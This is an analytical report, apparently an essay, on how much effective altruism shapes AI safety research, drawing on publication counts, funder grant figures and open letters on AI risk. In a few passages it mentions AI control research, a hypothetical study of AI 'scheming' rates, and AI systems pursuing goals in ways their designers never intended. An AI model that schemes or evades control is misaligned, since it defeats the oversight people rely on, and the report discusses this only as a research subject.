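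To find these articles, ETO had staff label a sample by hand, then used those labels to train a program that classified the English-language AI research in its database. Its definition covers work that helps AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, robustness, explainability and alignment, but excludes research agendas and most policy research. *Concrete Problems* would therefore probably be excluded even if it fell within the dates.

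Universities lead the list of organisations. Carnegie Mellon has 646 articles, Tsinghua University in Beijing 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494, ahead of MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Google is seventh with 363. No organisation is close to dominant, as the ten largest together account for at most 8% of the total.

Among companies, Google has the most articles, followed by Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Bosch, which makes car parts and power tools, has 93, more than Nvidia. Baidu is tenth with 76. OpenAI and Anthropic are prominent in AI safety but aren't in the top ten, perhaps because a scholarly database can miss research that a company posts on its own website.

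For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) checked the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of these companies. They found 80 papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving how people give feedback to AI systems, 19 were about interpretability and 10 were about robustness. They found none on controlling untrusted AIs.

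The figures are now old and leave out anything the companies kept private. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold safety research for commercial or security reasons. Their first version also missed some papers because of a mistake in their code, which matters more in a count of 80 than in one of 56,000.

In ETO's figures, Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew by 66%. Tsinghua had 145 articles among the most-cited tenth, more than any other organisation, compared with Carnegie Mellon's 126. McAleese's headcount, by contrast, listed only one technical group in China. Most authors at Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences probably have no connection with effective altruism, an Anglo-American movement about charitable giving, though nobody seems to have checked.

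China's real share is probably higher, because ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. However, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, found that Chinese researchers were less prominent in safety than in AI research as a whole. It also estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide.

ETO's editions are unreliable for measuring change over time. The American share was 40% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, then 30% in the next edition and 21% in the latest. A real change of that size is unlikely because each edition shares five of its six years with the one before. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the latest figures use more accurate records of where authors work, which may explain part of the fall.

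### How the starting list affects who looks central

The safety collection in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study has 1,780 papers. They started with the collection from *AI Safety for Everyone* and added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because so much safety research never appears in a journal. These 35 sources include Anthropic, METR, MIRI, Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but also Google, Meta and the British government's AI institute. If they kept all 383 papers from the earlier collection, nearly four-fifths of the new one came from these sources.

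That was a sensible way to find work that databases miss, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used it to study research topics, not institutions. A ranking of institutions based on the same papers would mostly reflect which institutions were on the list. For example, if a small EA-funded laboratory had written 40 papers, it would account for 2.2% of this collection but only 0.07% of ETO's.

| Study | How it found safety papers | Safety papers | Who or what appears central |
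|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Program trained on staff labels, run on English-language AI articles | About 56,000 | Universities in the US and China, then Google and Microsoft |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords and a language model, at twelve conferences | 2,874 safety-only, 609 mixed | A few authors with many collaborators |
| *Whose Safety?* | Language model with a narrow definition, at ten conferences | 2,182 | Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training |
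| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Earlier collection plus 35 chosen laboratories and researchers | 1,780 | The chosen laboratories, because of the method |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Keywords in two databases plus 11 influential papers | 383 | Engineering problems such as noisy data |
| Delaney and colleagues | Three chosen companies | 80 | The three companies, because of the method |

Ahmed and colleagues' fieldwork, which began with an EA fund, had the same limitation. A keyword search has the opposite fault. It gives a paper from a university department that makes image classifiers slightly more reliable the same weight as a paper from a laboratory that works only on alignment, and it misses the laboratory's forum posts.

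By ETO's count, EA-tied work would have to include more than 28,000 articles over six years to be the majority. Suppose that all 600 technical staff in McAleese's 2025 headcount had ties to EA and that the field had been that large throughout. Each of them would have had to produce almost eight articles a year, with no two of them working on the same article. Doubling the headcount would still leave almost four each. EA-linked grants also reach academics whom McAleese missed, but to make up the difference, those grants would have to have funded an enormous amount of ordinary research on robustness and explainability. Under ETO's broad definition, EA almost certainly doesn't account for most safety papers.

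The narrow definition leaves the question open. A majority of the 2,182 papers in *Whose Safety?* is at least 1,092, which a few hundred active researchers and their students could have written over six years. The study contains no evidence that people with ties to EA wrote that many, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Influence and motive

A count gives every paper the same weight, although a few papers determine what hundreds of others are about. Delaney and colleagues describe how researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as its source. The technique trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. It also made chatbots much more useful, and by 2024 the largest group of safety papers from the three companies was about improving human feedback.

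Citation counts partly correct for this. In ETO's data, Carnegie Mellon has more safety articles than Google (646 to 363) but fewer total citations (about 58,000 to 72,000), because its articles averaged 90.3 citations each and Google's averaged 199.5. But people also cite papers to criticise them, and well-known employers attract attention. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes earlier research by Färber and colleagues, who found that AI papers with company authors received more citations and more attention online than purely academic ones.

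Even a perfect citation count would miss influence over which papers get written. If a funder supports interpretability research and rejects a proposal to study hospital software, the interpretability papers are counted and the hospital study is never done.

Authors' motives are nearly as hard to determine. In *Whose Safety?*, 37% of safety abstracts described no harm. A researcher who explains how a language model stores facts might want to prevent human extinction, build a better product or finish a doctorate, and the abstract could be identical in all three cases. Whether a paper is really about safety is much easier to judge than whether its author accepts longtermism, yet it was the least reliable of the study's main labels. Two language models judged whether safety was a main goal of each paper or a side note. They agreed on 85% of papers, but their agreement was only moderate after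 correction for chance.

### Who paid for the papers

Funding should be easier to trace, because many papers name their funders in acknowledgements at the end. None of the safety studies above counts these acknowledgements, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly exclude the influence of private funding from their scope. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers AI research in general, extracting funders' names from papers at ten leading conferences and from the papers connected to them by citation. It lists 45,893 of the 114,090 papers as funded, or about 40%.

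A safety version would need at least two collections of papers, one broad and one narrow, because the definition could decide the result. Researchers would download the full papers, since titles and abstracts don't include acknowledgements. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* similarly took its data from conference PDFs. The researchers would then match each funder to a list of EA-linked grant-makers fixed in advance. The list would include old and new names, so that Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving counted as one.

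Some cases would be simple. *AI Safety for Everyone* thanks British public funders and a programme at Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. But *Whose Safety?* credits a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, so a researcher would also have to find out who funded that organisation. The same problem would arise for any paper written during a training programme like MATS. Counting only the funders named in each paper would miss a lot of EA money, but tracing every donation back to its origin might credit EA with work that its donors barely affected.

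The researchers would also have to decide how to divide credit. If one of a paper's ten authors had a grant from Coefficient Giving, fractional counting would record a tenth of an EA-funded paper. Whole counting, which ETO uses for countries and organisations, would record one. Reporting both would show how much of EA's apparent share came from small contributions to large teams.

Missing acknowledgements would be the biggest difficulty. Suppose that 40 of every 100 safety papers name a funder, and 10 of those 40 name one linked to EA. The true share could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 60 papers had EA money, to 70%, if all of them did. Researchers could narrow the range by checking grant databases and writing to a random sample of authors who named no funder. They would need to record employers separately, because a scientist at Google or Anthropic usually has a salary and no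 grant to acknowledge.

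## Grant records and research budgets

Many papers don't list their funders, so the funders themselves are a better source of evidence on money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building (courses, fellowships, conferences and career advice that bring people into the field). By September 2026, Coefficient was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

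A commitment can cover several years. Coefficient recently renewed its funding of Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a public list of its donations, shows $22.7 million from Coefficient for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total. So even if Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, the organisations it supports will spend much of that money after that year.

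### Coefficient's share of philanthropy

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient's $1 billion would be 54%. Coefficient's giving would more than double, while the other funders' combined giving would grow more than fivefold.

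The $409 million combines grants from two of Coefficient's funds, $324 million for work on AI and $85 million for work on global catastrophic risks in general. Without the general fund, Coefficient's share for 2025 falls to 67%. But Manifund points out that Coefficient's public database understates its AI grants. For example, it omits Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. With Coefficient's own 2025 total of $351 million, its share is 69%.

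Manifund's table also counts some money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small EA fund, put about $2 million into the first round of a new grant-making scheme called Lightcone Commons, and both have their own rows. Coefficient similarly supports BlueDot Impact, which then makes small grants. But even if every dollar from Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund in 2026 had been counted elsewhere in the table, removing that money would raise Coefficient's share only from 54% to 56%.

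More seriously, most of the 2026 figures are plans. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess. In June the foundation said it was finalising its AI grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview Philanthropy's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since removed. Macroscopic's "up to $100m" covers all its causes, including animal welfare. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2026, Coefficient's share would be 62%. The 2025 share is therefore much more reliable than the 2026 one. Both shares leave out most of the money for lobbying and elections, which moves through separate channels.

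Counting grants gives a different picture from counting dollars. Manifund found 232 Coefficient grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. A newcomer's first grant may well come from BlueDot, although BlueDot's total giving is a small fraction of Coefficient's.

### Which funders have ties to EA

Coefficient Giving clearly qualifies as an EA-linked funder. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It still invites funding applications for events about effective altruism. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore provided roughly four-fifths.

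Longview and Macroscopic probably qualify too, mainly because of the causes they support. Longview advises wealthy donors and has run funds for work on AI, nuclear weapons and possible digital minds, which are typical longtermist causes. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, supports AI safety, animal welfare and the welfare of AI systems, a combination that is rare outside EA.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder to classify. Jaan Tallinn has financed it since 2019, and most of its grants aim to reduce existential risk from AI. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which put the fund closer to the rationalist community's more pessimistic wing than to EA as a whole. But in 2026 Moskovitz became a second donor, agreeing to supply $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended in its main round. His contribution is large enough to treat the fund as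 EA-linked, though someone could reasonably disagree.

Schmidt Sciences funds academic science, and it pays for work that speeds up AI as well as work on safety. The advisory board of its AI safety programme includes Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient until 2025, but one adviser doesn't make Schmidt Sciences an EA organisation. The OpenAI Foundation isn't EA-linked either, though it has ties to the AI industry. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, runs the foundation's work on AI risks.

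| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 estimate, $ million | EA-linked? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Yes | Grew out of GiveWell and Good Ventures |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Yes | Longtermist causes |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Yes | Mix of causes typical of EA |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1 | 4 | Yes | Part of EA Funds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Borderline | Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
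| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Borderline | Rationalist evaluators, several EA-linked donors |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Borderline | Large grants from Coefficient |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Borderline | Many donors and independent grant-makers from the same network |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Unclear | Pools money from over a dozen donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Unclear | Many donors, run by a former BlackRock manager |
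| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Unclear | A German technology investor's foundation |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No | General science foundation |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No | Part-owner of OpenAI |

If the borderline funders count as EA-linked, the EA-linked share of the money in this table is 96% in 2025 and 77% in 2026. Excluding the borderline funders lowers these shares to 88% and 70%, and including both the borderline and unclear funders raises them to 98% and 85%. Classifying funders involves some judgement, but EA-linked funders account for at least half of the money under any reasonable classification.

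The Long-Term Future Fund, the funder with the most obvious EA label, has become less important. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, but its public records show only $1.2 million for 2025. EA Funds closed it in August 2026 and launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place. Meanwhile, EA-linked money for AI safety was growing faster than ever, so counting only funders with EA in their branding would wrongly suggest that the movement was retreating.

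### Governments, companies and universities

Manifund wrote its table for people looking for grants, so the table leaves out most of the other money spent on AI safety. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, pays its own researchers. Britain's science and technology department allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30.

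In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without specifying the number of years it covers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. At the same exchange rate, the institute's 2025/26 budget was about $89 million, a quarter of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but philanthropy has since grown so quickly that it may be ahead again.

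The Treasury's announcement also included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. Most of this money will fund the use of AI to find diseases or software weaknesses rather than work to make AI itself safer. If a very broad definition of AI safety included it, the announcement would contain more new public money than Coefficient committed in all of 2025.

Grants often combine public and private money. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million from several governments, AI companies and philanthropies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round that attracted over 800 applications from 466 institutions. One winning project belongs to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study how rules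 and incentives could help control AI. The programme shows that many researchers outside the usual safety organisations will work on alignment if someone pays them.

The United States is also paying universities for this kind of research. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a programme that the Pentagon research agency runs jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF) on interpretability, robustness against attack and AI control. DARPA received almost 130 responses when it asked universities for information. According to NSF's *AI Forge*, companies, universities and government will choose the projects together. EverGlade, a consultancy, expects projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to its summary, *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. The programme's total budget isn't public. Twenty projects at $1.5 million each, the amount Manifund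 gives for the second round, would cost $30 million.

AI companies may spend more on safety than any government, but they don't publish their safety budgets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes in its letter that some people the organization tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies. If 300 people at these companies focus on safety, in line with Olson's rough estimate, and each costs $1–2 million a year, the companies spend $300–600 million a year on safety staff. Computing power for their experiments would add to that, perhaps a great deal.

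Companies also give some money and computing power to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million, including the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State University and the University of Toronto. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid for the fund together with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two older American foundations. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

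University salaries are the hardest part to estimate. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data institute at Ohio State University, reports that researchers there have received over $800,000 from Coefficient and about $592,000 from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety. The university presumably pays most of the professors' ordinary salaries, which no list of grants includes. ETO's broad count implies more than 9,000 safety articles a year worldwide. These articles would cost about $467 million a year if each required $50,000 in staff time and equipment, a guess that is probably low.

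Adding these amounts to the 2025 total changes the EA-linked share a great deal.

| What the total includes | Total for 2025 | EA-linked share |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's 13 funders | $566 million | 96% |
| Plus the UK AI Security Institute | $655 million | 83% |
| Plus safety staff at AI companies | $955 million to $1.26 billion | 43–57% |
| Plus university research, broadly defined | $1.42–1.72 billion | 31–38% |

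The last two rows rest on guesses, but most of the missing items, such as companies' computing costs and other governments' budgets, would lower the EA-linked share further. EA-linked funders therefore supply most of the philanthropic money, perhaps about half of the money for safety research in the narrow sense, and almost certainly a minority of the money for AI safety in the broad sense.

EA-linked funding grew so much in 2026 that its share now depends heavily on how multi-year grants are counted. If companies and universities spent the same as in 2025, EA-linked funders would supply 48–53% of even the broadest total, or 37–42% if Coefficient's commitments cover two years on average. Company spending has probably risen too, which would lower both figures.

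### Two organisations' donors

Epoch AI, for example, depends heavily on Coefficient for donations. It lists donations of at least $70,000, and those with stated amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of this, or 96%. Its share of Epoch AI's total income must be lower, because Epoch AI also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the British government, though it doesn't say how much they pay.

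FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, has more varied funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as the main sources of its 2025 commitments. FAR.AI argues that having several funders helps it stay independent. But three of the five are linked, because Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both he and Schmidt Sciences gave to the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI doesn't say how much each funder gave, so Coefficient could have given a fifth of the money or nearly all of it.

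Epoch and FAR.AI both receive EA funding. Someone counting EA-funded research would probably include all of Epoch's work, but would need FAR.AI's accounts to decide how much of FAR.AI's work to include.

### How much EA money goes to AI

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient granted roughly $840 million in 2025, of which nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, most of it for AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. By contrast, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that global health had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

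Both statements can be true because Jacobin's figures cover one funder in one year, while Robinson was describing the whole movement over many years. The movement includes many people who give a tenth of their income to malaria charities and never deal with Coefficient.

AI safety also rose from about a quarter of Coefficient's giving in 2024, when it committed $168 million, to about a third in 2025, when it committed $351 million. These shares rely on Berger's statement that total giving grew by more than 50% in 2025 to over $1 billion, which puts the 2024 total at roughly $670 million. Jacobin's figure of 58% for long-term risks is higher partly because it includes work on pandemics. It also relies on a grants database that seems to be missing at least $160 million of Coefficient's giving for the year. If all the missing grants went to other causes, Jacobin's figure would fall to about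 49%.

Robinson's claim may not hold for long if Coefficient commits over $1 billion to AI safety every year. Coefficient says it is also giving much more to global health and farm-animal welfare in 2026, but hasn't published comparable totals.

Jacobin also argues that AI safety funding mostly supports a self-selecting community of EA researchers and activists. This fairly describes some field-building. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which trains newcomers and gives them grants to change careers. Many of the safety organisations they might then join also depend on Coefficient. Jacobin's description is less accurate for Coefficient's grants to professors at Ohio State, or for its initial $10 million to help Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

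Jacobin also argues that AI safety can't be a neglected cause when Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion. But a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect from its products, so it is very weak evidence of how much anyone spends on making AI safe.

### Whether funding shapes the research

There is good evidence that EA-linked money affects which questions researchers study. In early 2025 Coefficient's technical team published a detailed list of research directions it wanted to support, and its grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Tailwind automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a project to make hospital software more reliable would probably need funding from elsewhere.

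Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to grow in directions it likes. It says it asks its strongest grantees how they could use more money and is proud when they return with bigger plans. Redwood Research, a laboratory that helped to establish AI control as a subject, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. A typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation.

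In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that many AI safety organisations got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures through Coefficient. He also noted that Good Ventures had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital systems could be sentient, and organisations associated with the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI. MIRI's loss of support shows that EA-linked funders and the older AI safety organisations sometimes have different priorities, and that the whole field can depend heavily on one donor's preferences.

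Funders may also care about what people say in public. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it does not want to recommend work likely to "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In 2026 it did not take forward some applications that its evaluators had recommended. This approach could discourage legitimate criticism as well as reckless statements, because applicants may not know where the limit is.

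It is much harder to show that funding changes what researchers find, though it plausibly could. Researchers at a laboratory with one main funder may worry that a reassuring result would make their next grant less likely, so they might publish alarming results quickly and keep checking the reassuring ones. No study seems to have tested whether EA-funded researchers report more danger than others studying the same question.

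Such a study would have to account for self-selection. Suppose EA-funded teams found "scheming" in 60% of their experiments and other teams found it in 30%. The funder might have biased the results, but people who already expected scheming might also have chosen harder tests and applied to funders who shared their concern. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same models and tests, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing who funded them.

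Berger recognises part of the problem, warning in the letter against the trap of a "strategic funder" that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". Berger also says that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its money across different approaches. This gives some protection against a mistaken strategy, but the same organisation still chooses which approaches to fund.

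Another reply concerns financial interests. Coefficient and Good Ventures sometimes invest in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity. In October 2026 they said that by default they would give their shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they would not profit from the AI policies they support. This addresses financial conflicts of interest, but not the possibility that a funder prefers certain conclusions because it sincerely believes them.

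Epoch depends on Coefficient's funding but seems not to have to agree with it. Epoch says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. It makes no policy recommendations, and when choosing partners, it looks for full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also worked with OpenAI on a mathematics benchmark that may help companies improve their models. These are Epoch's own descriptions, but the benchmark is public, and a funder that required agreement with the most pessimistic view of AI would probably not have supported it.

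Ideas can also spread beyond the funders that first supported them. AI control grew partly out of Redwood's work and is now one of AI Forge's main subjects. The programme's second round, described on GovSignals, covers how people can keep authority over AI agents and control AI systems that do research by themselves. It is correct to count these projects as government-funded, but their research questions draw partly on work that EA-linked donors paid for. The Pentagon has its own reasons to want AI systems that obey orders, so EA's influence may explain the programme's vocabulary better than it explains the Pentagon's interest in the subject.

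### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees could soon change all these proportions. Jacobin reported in late November 2026 that the company's public share offering had just opened at around $1.5 trillion. A public market makes it much easier for founders and employees to sell their shares, and many have said they will give away a lot of the money.

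All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer calculated that these pledges were worth a total of about $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. If the founders kept the same stakes, a $1.5 trillion valuation would raise that to about $149 billion. Other employees have also pledged shares. But the founders' pledges are reportedly not legally binding, the share price could fall, and the money may go to many causes besides AI safety.

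Coefficient is preparing for large new donors, although it says the amount and timing of their money are unclear. Its team for working with outside donors grew from two people to ten in 2025, and it wants organisations to expand now so that they can use the money well later. Expanding too early is risky. Some people left their jobs for projects that relied on FTX's money, which then disappeared.

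New donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but might not reduce its dependence on AI companies. Some effective altruists worry that Anthropic's founders and staff will favour the kind of technical research the company already does, and that campaigns to slow or stop AI will get very little. The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, but few other funders are likely to turn down such large sums.

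This money may or may not count as EA-linked, depending on whether the test is how the donors identify or who chooses the grants. Dario and Daniela Amodei both reject the EA label, so their donations would not count under the first test. They would count under the second if the Amodeis asked Coefficient or Longview, which are EA-linked funders, to choose the grants. If a tenth of the founders' pledges went to AI safety over ten years, it would add about $1.5 billion a year. Added to Manifund's estimates for 2026, that amount would raise the EA-linked share of philanthropic funding from 77% to 87% if EA-linked funders directed it, and lower the share to 43% if they did not.

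## Open letters and the scientists who signed them

Open letters list their signatories, so they are better evidence of who speaks publicly for AI safety than grant records, which show only who pays for the work. Since 2023, scientists, company employees and public figures have signed a series of letters warning about advanced AI.

Organisers write each letter and invite people to sign, and those invited mostly just accept or refuse the text. In the best-known cases, organisers with ties to EA or related movements gathered signatures from people far outside them. If most letters work this way, EA could influence which warnings the public hears even though few of the signatories are effective altruists.

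### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw existing products.

The institute is a borderline case under the funding test. Its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). When the letter came out, the European Union's register of lobbyists listed the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder, with smaller support from Founders Pledge, a group close to effective altruism. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, gave the institute its largest gift, cryptocurrency that raised about $665 million. The institute shares EA's concern about extinction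 and a few of its donors, but most of its money came from rich individuals acting on their own.

The letter's signatures were poorly verified at first. Before the press embargo ended, the list included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, whose own company the letter asked to stop work. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice-president, confirmed to Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). Pranksters also added China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter, according to Asia Business Daily (*'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*).

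The total number of signatures is also uncertain. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 in the first days, and two MIT students put the figure at over 50,000 within two months. The institute's published list has a little over 30,000 names, perhaps because the institute never managed to verify the rest. These problems matter less for the famous researchers on the list, since the institute had personally approached hundreds of them weeks before publication.

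### Why people signed it

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. Their 143 emails produced 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Participants later read and approved the students' account of their opinions.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. They mainly wanted to get the attention of regulators, the public and the companies. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the names at the top of the list would attract publicity. Moshe Vardi of Rice University signed even though he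 "disagreed with almost every line".

Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in the letter. Vardi worried about political polarisation and convincing phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, feared mass unemployment and scams using cloned voices. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay and treatment of the people in Kenya who moderate violent content for technology companies, a complaint more common in AI ethics. At the other extreme, the software researcher James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

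Some answers don't fit neatly on either side. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, worried about propaganda and compared releasing a chatbot to letting the public test an untried bridge. He also explained that a system may pursue the goal its designers specified in ways they never wanted, which is close to the argument behind Bostrom's paperclip story. He traced this idea to Norbert Wiener rather than to anyone in EA.

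This is good evidence that people can sign a letter despite serious disagreements. It is weaker evidence of how many signatories disagreed, because about three-quarters of those contacted did not take part. Critics had been attacking the letter for weeks by the time of the interviews, so signatories with reservations had more reason to reply than those who simply agreed with the text. Struckman and Kupiec also don't publish an exact count of the people who rejected the apocalyptic scenarios.

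The interviews suggest that the organisers had more influence than the list of signatories implies. Vardi mostly rejected the text but made it more credible by signing it, and few newspaper readers would have known about the phishing emails.

### The one-sentence statement

Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety left much less room for such differences in its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023. The center wrote that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It said it wanted to make it easier to voice such fears and to show how many experts shared them.

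The organiser had financial ties to EA. Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $5.2 million for general support in 2022, and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX gave it about $6.5 million that year. But the first two signatories listed, Hinton and Bengio, had made their careers in machine learning long before EA had money to give.

The extinction statement is much better evidence of a tie by belief than the pause letter, because someone who signed a sentence about extinction can't easily say later that they only meant to warn about misinformation. But we can't tell from a signature how likely the signatory thought extinction was, since someone who put the chance at 1% could sign in good conscience, as could someone who put it at 80%.

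The statement also made no specific demands, which probably helped it attract AI companies. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that Musk was the only head of an AI company to back the pause letter, while the leaders of all the major companies signed the extinction statement. When the Future of Life Institute later called for restrictions, those leaders again did not sign on.

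The centre checked identities by email and published only names above a certain level of prominence. This avoided another fake signature like the one in Bill Gates's name, but it also means the list can't show what proportion of ordinary researchers agreed. The surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of that, despite their low response rates.

### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a stronger demand. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all of humanity, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) describes the signatories as a mix of AI scientists, celebrities, politicians and religious leaders. About 134,000 people have signed, according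 to the institute's website.

Effective altruists can only be a small part of such a list. Even if all 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 headcount of AI safety workers had signed, they would have made up less than 1% of the names. The signatories also include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, who have little in common politically with each other and even less with effective altruists.

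Even the statement's most expert supporters didn't all read it the same way. Its text calls for a "prohibition", but The Decoder reported that Stuart Russell described it to journalists as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Many other signatories presumably meant a ban.

### The letters of 2026

The institute used a similar approach in March 2026 for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI. This time organisations endorsed the text as well, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and campaign groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. A teachers' union has reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on EA.

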